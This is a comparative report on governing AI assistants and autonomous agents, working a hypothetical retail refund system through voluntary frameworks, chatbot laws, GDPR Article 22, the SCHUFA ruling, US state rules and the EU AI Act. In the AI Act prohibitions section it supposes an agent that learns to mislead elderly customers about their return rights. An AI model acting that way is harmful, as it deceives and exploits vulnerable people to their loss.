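# Governing AI Systems That Assist and AI Systems That Act: Existing Frameworks and Their Gaps

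## How an assistant differs from an agent

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, contracts and internal rules that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and organisations developed most of these rules for AI-assisted systems, which produce an answer, a score or a recommendation that a person reads and decides whether to use. Since about 2023, technology companies have also been building AI agents on the same technology. An agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through other software, with limited human direction. It can update a customer database, send an email or make a payment, often as one step in a long series. Rules that rely on a person reading an output before anything happens therefore work poorly for agents.

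### Models, systems, tools and the people answerable for them

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. Most current agents use a large language model, which produces text. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. A system is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, written instructions and stored information. A tool is a function the system can call to reach other software, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service.

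The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as having the same core as a simple language-model application, plus planning, tools and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes how these parts work together. An ordinary program prompts the model, reads the resulting text as a function call, runs that function on an outside service, feeds the result back into the model's input, and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. Because the model produces only text and the surrounding program turns that text into actions, testing the model alone does not establish what the agent can do.

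The terms for the two main responsible parties come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 without changing either definition, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. An affected person is someone who is subject to a decision but neither built nor deployed the system.

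### Three arrangements in one invented case

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. It buys refund software from a vendor, which built the software on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor is the provider of the system, the other company is the provider of the model, the retailer is the deployer, and the customers are the affected persons. The software could come in three versions.

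Version A is a chatbot. An employee gives it the customer's message and it drafts a reply. The employee decides about the refund, corrects the draft and sends it.

Version B is a decision aid. It reads the request and the order history and recommends that the retailer pay or refuse. The employee accepts or overrules the recommendation and releases any payment.

Version C is an agent. It reads the request, looks up the order, applies the returns policy, decides, and pays the refund or sends the refusal itself. Each refund or refusal is a system-made decision, a choice affecting people or property that an AI system both makes and carries out. Because these decisions take effect without a person approving each one, version C is also a fully agentic system.

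The same contrast appears in other domains. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, give the example of a generative system that proposes a travel itinerary and an agent that also books it and checks it against the traveller's other commitments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The distinction doesn't depend on machines having minds. Osmond and Jego object to official texts that credit software with judgement, and they describe autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's text and the function that runs. That description fits "decides" in version C, where the output triggers a payment that nobody confirms first.

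### Autonomy as a design choice

Autonomy is a matter of degree, and a system's developers choose the degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user. It keeps the model, tools and request the same across levels to show that autonomy can change without a change in capability. In its example, a user asks an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The right-hand column below applies the user roles to the refund case.

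| User's role | How the research request proceeds | The same role in refund work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code on request. | An employee handles the case and calls on the software for a draft or a recommendation. |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share. | Employee and agent share the queue, and the employee can take over any case. |
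| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over. | The agent runs the case and asks the employee how to treat an unusual one. |
| Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs a password, meets a failure it cannot resolve, or reaches an action that requires sign-off. | The agent pays ordinary refunds and stops for approval above a set amount. |
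| Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. | The agent pays every refund, and the employee can only watch or shut it down. |

Versions A and B leave the employee as operator. Version C makes the employee an approver if the retailer adds an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person permits the next action, and an observer if it doesn't. The vendor could switch the employee between these two roles by changing a setting, without changing the model. A highly capable agent can also run at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow task.

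Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking for feedback. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between autonomy and "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. A software-engineering agent that can search and read any file unprompted, but can't write to any, has high autonomy and a small action-space. The retailer can therefore control version C in two separate ways, by capping how much the agent can pay and by deciding when it must ask.

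*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' internal agents by risk, traces scales like this one to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation and to the engineering standard for driving automation. It adopts the five user roles, while IMDA adapts them into four levels, with no separate consultant role. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A retailer whose supplier promises "user approval" for large refunds should therefore ask whether the user is a person.

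Osmond and Jego reject the idea of levels. They argue that an agent differs in kind from a language model because it has the repeating loop and the tools, and a plain chatbot has neither. Putting both on one spectrum, they argue, hides the engineering decisions that create the risk. They are right that a chatbot does not become an agent because its user stops paying attention. But their description of autonomy depends on a missing confirmation step, and a developer can require confirmation for every action, for some actions or for none. The five roles measure how often a person has to agree before the software acts, which is a matter of degree even though whether it can act at all is a yes-or-no fact about how it was built.

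### Impact, goals and range

Ranking systems by autonomy alone would not help set priorities, because an unattended calculator would rank above a closely supervised payment agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe agents along four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal pursued directly, through many subgoals that the agent must balance and order, to goals that the agent generates itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks the agent can handle.

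Assistants and agents differ most in efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive it from how much an agent can change and whether it operates in a simulation, in a "mediated" environment where its outputs reach the world only through people, or in physical space. A system that only observes scores 0 in all three. An agent with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one. Versions A and B clearly operate in a mediated environment. Version C fits less well because it moves money without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object, and the matrix has no column for direct action on digital systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility may need to be added. For an agent that makes payments, I expect those three to matter more than the choice of column.

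Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles of real systems illustrate how much tools matter. They give ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. Newer models have replaced both, and the two differ in more than their tools, so the comparison is rough. But even a single model's profile can vary greatly with the tools and environment a deployer gives it. The deployer therefore needs to assess the specific deployment, and reassess it when the tools or environment change.

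### From an output to a sequence of actions

With version A, the retailer governs an output and can check whether the draft is accurate, fair and polite before the customer sees it. With version C, it governs an action, so accuracy is no longer enough. The agent may be correct that a customer deserves a refund but have no authority to pay one of that size. It also matters how easily the action can be reversed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails outside parties.

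Agents also act in sequences, and a sequence can go wrong even when every step looks acceptable. Version C might grant a partial refund, then a goodwill credit, then a replacement, each within its limit but together worth more than the purchase. Errors also carry forward into later steps. In IMDA's example from supply-chain management, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock.

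Suppose version C takes five steps per request, gets each step right 99% of the time, and makes errors independently. The chance of a faultless request is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so roughly 490 of the 10,000 monthly requests would contain at least one wrong step. Assuming independence is generous, because an agent that misreads a clause of the returns policy may misapply it to every customer it concerns. IMDA also warns that agents act too fast for oversight to catch every unauthorised action in time.

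Version B could make the same mistakes, but an employee has to approve its recommendation before the payment goes out. That employee can notice an odd case, reject the recommendation, and explain the outcome to the customer afterwards. Employees do this imperfectly, and some approve whatever the system recommends. Still, the retailer relies on that employee for much of its control over version B. Version C has no such employee, so the retailer has to provide these checks and explanations some other way or go without them.

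### What official definitions include

Officials and companies do not agree on what an agent is. IMDA states that there is no consensus. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find the same disagreement among developers. OpenAI defines agents by what they accomplish independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them by the model's control over its own processes and tools. In a working paper comparing thirteen governance instruments, Penn State law professor Larry Catá Backer uses a working description of agents as systems capable of "sustained, multi-step, tool-using autonomous action" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective*, 2026).

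The wording of a definition matters because legal duties apply to whatever meets it. The *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) call the definition of an AI system "decisive" for understanding the scope of the AI Act. That definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Because it includes both recommendations and decisions, it does not distinguish version B from version C. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states, as a preliminary view, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them.

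Other authorities have tried to describe agents specifically. Chinese authorities did so in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), and Osmond and Jego collect several more descriptions. The table applies six wordings to version C, assuming that a single model runs it and does not learn while in use. Only the AI Act's wording comes from binding legislation.

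| Origin of the wording | What a system must do to meet it | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Infer from input how to generate outputs, including decisions | Included, as are versions A and B |
| Singapore (IMDA) | Usually, plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal | Included |
| China (Xinhua) | Perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously | Included if stored order records count as memory |
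| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI" | Coordinate several communicating sub-agents | Excluded; it is merely an "AI agent" |
| New South Wales | Decide, act and adapt continuously through learning | Doubtful, since the model does not learn |
| New Zealand | Perform tasks by designing its own workflow and using tools | Included if it chooses its own steps |

Under the European Data Protection Supervisor's wording, the vendor could bring version C into the category by splitting it into several cooperating agents, even if every refund stayed the same. Osmond and Jego make the same objection in general terms, arguing that the capacity to do harm comes from the loop and the tool permissions, regardless of the number of models. The New South Wales wording has a different weakness, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, and what looks like learning is often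 stored text that the program adds to the next prompt. Whichever definition applies, a retailer deciding how to treat its own software can start with what the software has permission to change and whether anyone must confirm the change first, both of which an engineer can verify.

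## Rules that govern chatbots and decision aids

Few rules now in force depend on what software has permission to change. Outside the EU AI Act, a company that runs a chatbot or a decision aid mostly deals with voluntary risk management frameworks, state laws on chatbots that talk to the public, and data protection rules on fully automated decisions. The data protection rules are the oldest. France restricted such decisions in 1978, and the EU followed in its 1995 data protection directive. These rules also come closest to covering agents, because legislators wrote them for cases in which a machine's decision takes effect.

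### Voluntary frameworks for managing risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. To "govern" is to set policies and name the people accountable for each system. To "map" is to describe the setting, the people affected and what could go wrong. To "measure" is to test for those risks and track them. To "manage" is to decide which risks to treat, treat them, and be ready to switch the system off. For refund version B, the retailer would put a manager in charge of the tool, list the ways a wrong recommendation could hurt a customer, and compare a sample of recommendations with the returns policy. It would then fix, restrict or withdraw the tool.

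NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, applies the same functions to twelve risks that generative models create or worsen. These include "confabulation", meaning confidently worded false content, and "human-AI configuration", which covers people who rely on a system too much, treat it as human or become emotionally entangled with it. Both risks fit version A well, where the main danger is that an employee sends a false draft without reading it properly.

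An appendix to NIST's framework lists systems that decide autonomously alongside systems that defer to an expert or offer an additional opinion. The framework recommends that the organisation define people's roles in each arrangement, but lets it choose which arrangement to use. NIST has since begun separate work on agents.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to control its AI systems. An organisation that adopts the standard must assess risks and possible effects on individuals and society, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. The standard's list of controls includes keeping event logs while a system is in use. Adoption is voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify compliance, and customers can require the certificate by contract.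 The certificate covers the management system within a declared scope and doesn't show that any particular product works. A retailer whose vendor is certified should ask whether the scope includes the refund software, and whether that software was included before or after the vendor turned it into an agent.

The standard assumes an accountable organisation with people who review how the process performs. It does not specify whether anyone checks individual outputs. Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* finds that ISO/IEC 42001 gives no practical guidance on setting boundaries for autonomous behaviour, and that the NIST framework defines no thresholds for acceptable autonomy. The institute sells assessments, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the refund case supports its findings. The retailer could carry out all four NIST functions and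 hold an ISO certificate whether it capped version C's payments at €50 or at €50,000.

Legislators sometimes give such frameworks legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a safe harbour for companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the law that replaced it dropped that protection, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026).

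### Laws on chatbots

Most chatbot laws regulate what companies tell users. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids companies from using a bot to mislead people online about the bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. Maine's broader 2025 law requires notice whenever a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human. In Utah, a business must disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and members of regulated professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions.

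Operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, have heavier duties. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires them to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a comparable protocol and a disclosure that the chatbot is not human where a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The California law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exclude bots that only provide customer service, so neither covers the refund software.

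These laws are based on the assumption that the danger comes from conversation, in which a person may mistake the chatbot for a human or come to depend on it. Version A raises no disclosure problem, since an employee sends every reply. Version C writes to customers directly, so it may need a notice saying that it is an AI. But a notice on the email refusing a refund would satisfy a disclosure law even if the agent had misread the returns policy or had no permission to refuse a refund of that size.

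### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data. In the refund case, the controller is the retailer, even if it bought the software from a vendor.

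The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, when it found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts through solely automated decisions even though staff had played a role, which the court considered little more than symbolic.

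The decision must also have a legal effect or one of similar significance. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Under the guidelines, an effect may also qualify if it is lasting, considerably changes a person's choices or circumstances, or excludes them from something.

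Refunds show how uncertain this test can be. A customer who returns an online purchase within the EU's 14-day withdrawal period has a legal right to the money. A wrongful refusal arguably has a legal effect because it denies that right. But the customer can still enforce the right, so one could also argue that the refusal has only a practical effect. On that view, the amount and the customer's circumstances matter. Withholding €15 would rarely be significant, but withholding €4,000 from someone who needs it for rent might be, and so might marking the customer as a fraudster and closing the account.

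If a decision meets both conditions, the controller may make it only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, but sheer volume can make human handling impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one opening. The retailer would struggle to argue this for 10,000 requests a month if its employees handled the same number with version B. It could ask for consent instead, but customers would need a real choice, which in practice means also offering them a decision by a person.

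Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health information. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data. A pharmacy would therefore generally need explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest before its refund agent could use those details to make a significant decision.

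Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If version C refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 requests and one in ten of those customers asks for a person, the retailer has 200 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, it needs 50 hours of staff time a month, from people who can read the file and reverse the agent's decision.

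### The SCHUFA judgment

A decision aid could avoid Article 22 if its recommendation did not count as a decision. The Court of Justice addressed that possibility on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency about the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how the scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

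The court held that the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under these rules, and the lender would owe one but would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody invokes the right.

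SCHUFA makes it harder to treat tools like version B as mere decision aids. If employees almost always follow the recommendation, it may count as the decision even though an employee clicks "accept" each time. But a high acceptance rate can also mean that the software is usually right, so the retailer should check whether employees read the file and ever depart from the recommendation for good reasons. SCHUFA also involved two organisations, one of which held the explanation while the other refused the loan. The court was concerned that this left a gap in legal protection. That gap is smaller when a single retailer runs the tool and makes the decision, so a later court could limit the ruling to cases like SCHUFA.

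### The pending EU change and the new UK rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, while the new version would state when a company may make them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would remove the retailer's main difficulty with version C, though customers would keep the right to human intervention. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

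None of this is law yet, and the 2018 wording applies until the EU institutions adopt a change. The Council of the EU, through which member states' governments negotiate, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not adopted a position, and that talks on a final text cannot start until it does. The Council may not support the change to Article 22. An early draft of its position appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But governments revised the text several times over the following months, so a company that needs the Council's position would need to check the agreed mandate, document 14756/26.

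The United Kingdom has already made a larger change. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". A company may generally make significant decisions this way if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. The older restrictions survive mainly for sensitive data. Ministers can also set what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations, without a new Act.

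For version C, the retailer needs an exception to make a significant automated refusal in the EU, but in the UK it can usually make one without an exception if it provides the required safeguards.

### California and Colorado

Two American states will start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. California's privacy regulator issued that state's rules under its consumer privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a "significant decision". Such a decision grants or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses must give notice beforehand, explain their use of the technology on request, and usually let people opt out. In many cases, they can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has authority to overturn the decision.

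A Californian business's use of a decision aid falls completely outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in important decisions about people's lives, which EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes as the first American law of its kind. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay its start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced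 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, the lease or purchase of a home, financial or lending services, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A recommendation or a ranking can meet this test, so the law can still cover a decision aid when a person is involved in the decision.

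A deployer in Colorado must announce that it uses the technology. If the outcome is adverse, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and understand the main factors behind the output, and must not "default to the system output". Developers must give deployers the information they need to comply, including the system's known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

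Colorado has a separate exclusion for general-purpose chatbots, which applies if nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. On a plain reading, an employer that configured such a chatbot to reject job applicants would lose the exclusion even if the policy forbade it.

### The refund software under these rules

Neither American law covers an ordinary retail refund, because neither lists retail purchases among the fields it regulates. That changes if the retailer also uses the software to decide who may pay in instalments, because that is lending. In the table, version B's employees are assumed to review cases properly unless otherwise stated.

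| Rule | Version A drafts | Version B recommends | Version C decides and acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disclosure laws | Don't apply; an employee sends the reply | Don't apply | May require a notice in messages to customers |
| GDPR Article 22 | Doesn't apply | Applies to significant decisions if review is token, and possibly if employees draw strongly on the recommendation | Applies to refusals with legal or similarly significant effects |
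| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Don't apply | Apply to significant decisions only without meaningful human involvement | Apply to significant refusals, which are usually lawful with safeguards |
| California, refunds | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California, instalment credit | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Colorado, refunds | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
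| Colorado, instalment credit | Doesn't apply to drafting alone | Applies if the recommendation affects the outcome | Applies |

Ordinary data protection and consumer laws still apply even where a rule on automated decisions doesn't. For instance, the retailer must have a lawful basis for using the order history and must honour the customer's right to return goods. But those duties would be the same if an employee made the decision.

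Existing law already covers some uses of agents. A lender in Frankfurt that lets an agent refuse loans is subject to Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the article doesn't mention agents. It applies once the agent has refused a named person something important, regardless of whether the agent used tools or how many steps it took.

### Where automated-decision law stops

Much of what agents do doesn't end in one important refusal to one named person. If version C wrongly withholds €12 from each of 400 customers, the retailer keeps €4,800 it owes them, but probably none of them has suffered a significant effect. Small actions can also add up against a single customer. The agent might ask for another photograph, take a week to reply, offer store credit instead of cash, and lower the customer's priority for next time. Each step is trivial, but together they may amount to a refusal. Article 22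 refers to "a decision" and gives no method for combining several. In SCHUFA, the court described a decision as a broad concept that can include many kinds of act. This helps somewhat, but the court was explaining why a score could qualify, not how to combine acts that don't qualify separately.

The decision can also be hard to locate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and treats an agent's decision as distinct from both the model's output and the action that follows. In version B, a person can point to each stage. In version C, the step that settles the outcome may come early and look routine. Suppose the agent searches for orders under the customer's new email address, finds nothing, and correctly applies the policy that refunds require an order. The harm appears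 at the refusal, but the choice of search caused it, so a customer who contests the refusal needs a reviewer who can see that search.

The problem grows when agents from several companies contribute to a decision. SCHUFA involved only two organisations, one that calculated a score and one that acted on it. If a fraud-checking agent, a payment agent and a retailer's agent each pass on part of the result, it may be unclear which output the others drew on strongly and which company can explain it.

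Colorado's wording works somewhat better because its definition of a consequential decision includes an "action". But the statute excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, as well as administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management that don't materially influence access to a service. An agent's intermediate steps often look like routing or triage. A deployer could therefore classify most of them as excluded, and be right about each, until one turned out to have determined the outcome.

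Article 22 and its British and American counterparts also apply only when personal data is processed. An agent that orders stock, sets a single price for all shoppers or deletes a production database may process none, but its actions may still harm people. If an agent invents an inventory figure and a warehouse cancels shifts as a result, the workers lose wages through a decision that didn't involve their data. The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which could have widened this gap. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed to keep the existing definition.

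Human review is also a problem because in the EU, the UK and California it determines whether the rule applies. A deployer that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to add human approval. Suppose the retailer adds an approval step to version C and gives one full-time employee all 10,000 requests. Working 160 hours a month, the employee would have about 58 seconds for each. They would see a proposed refund or refusal, perhaps with a short explanation written by the same model, and would have little time to check which orders the agent searched or which clause it applied. This review would probably fail California's test and the European guidelines, since under both the reviewer should consider information beyond the output. But a regulator would have to investigate to find that out, and meanwhile the retailer would be treating its agent as a decision aid.

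The safeguards also mostly come too late for an agent whose actions are hard to undo. Human intervention can fix a refused refund, since the retailer can pay a week later, but it does little for a customer whose personal details the agent has emailed to the wrong address. And because these laws protect the person a decision is about, they don't protect the retailer. If version C pays €50,000 to a customer who was owed €50, Article 22 doesn't apply, since the customer has no adverse decision to contest. Only a limit on what the agent may pay would have prevented the loss, and none of the rules described here requires one.

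## Applying the EU AI Act to a chatbot, a decision aid and an agent

The EU AI Act doesn't require a payment limit for ordinary refunds either. It regulates AI systems mainly by the use their provider intends, and general-purpose models by their capabilities. To find its duties for a product, a company has to check whether the product is an AI system, whether the Act prohibits its use, whether that use is high-risk, whether transparency duties apply, and whether the model inside the product carries systemic risk. Several sets of duties can apply at once. The Act also covers vendors outside the EU, because Article 2 applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

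### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In 2026, lawmakers used the AI part of the Digital Omnibus to postpone the Act's most demanding duties, which concern high-risk systems. That part took effect on 27 July 2026, while the package's changes to data protection law were still pending. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervision and conformity assessment.

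| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement against prohibited practices and against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
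| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for it, they apply only once its design changes significantly, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

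### The definition and the prohibitions

All three versions of the refund software meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system meets it. A script that pays every refund under €20 with a valid order number, using only rules its programmers wrote, would fall outside the Act even though it also moves money without anyone's approval.

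The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. For agents, the Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and warns that developers may need to design safeguards against both. Suppose the vendor trains version C to keep refund costs down, and it learns to tell elderly customers that they have no right to return anything. The bans cover techniques that have the effect of distorting people's choices, even if nobody intended it. But the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and losing a €15 refund rarely would.

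### Why refunds fall outside the high-risk list

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this category by excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

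The annex doesn't mention retail refunds, and the European Commission treats its list of uses as exhaustive. The draft guidelines also exclude systems that make some more serious decisions of the same kind, such as whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much the insurer should pay. A system that handles complaints about refused loans is excluded too, provided it doesn't reassess the customer's creditworthiness. Given these exclusions, it is clear that a system that decides retail refunds isn't high-risk under the annex.

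The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only where the risk is comparable to that of uses already listed. A general category for agents that move money would need a new law.

Under the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a person to the process doesn't change whether the rules apply. The Commission classifies a system only by its intended use, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". This removes the incentive to add a token approval step. It also means that the Act attaches no consequence to the change from version B to version C. The vendor could remove the employee's approval and let the software pay refunds by itself, and the system would stay in the same category.

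### Adding credit or hiring

Suppose the retailer lets customers pay in instalments and uses the software to decide who qualifies. Annex III covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. The European Commission limits this to essential services, which include ordinary loans and credit but not special loans for leisure or travel. A travel agency that finances only holidays might therefore fall outside the category, but a department store that uses one system to finance both refrigerators and holidays would not, because a system intended for both kinds of credit is high-risk.

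Article 6(3) exempts some systems within the listed uses if they don't materially influence the outcome. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. Version B would not qualify if used for credit decisions, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation on a case too decisive to count as preparation. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, and assessing someone's ability to repay normally involves profiling.

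Similarly, if the retailer uses the software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the software is high-risk even though a manager makes the final choice, because it only has to influence the hiring process appreciably to qualify. A tool that converts CVs to another format or displays an unaltered employment history may not be high-risk. The high-risk list also covers managing existing staff, so the refund software could become high-risk if the vendor added a feature to version B that scored employees on how often they overruled its recommendations.

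| Function | Version A drafts | Version B recommends | Version C decides and acts | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | None of the high-risk duties |
| Instalment credit | Not high-risk if it only writes up an employee's decision | High-risk | High-risk | Provider and deployer duties, plus an assessment by the retailer of the effects on fundamental rights |
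| Hiring | Not high-risk if it only writes up a manager's decision | High-risk | High-risk | Provider and deployer duties; no such assessment for an ordinary private employer |

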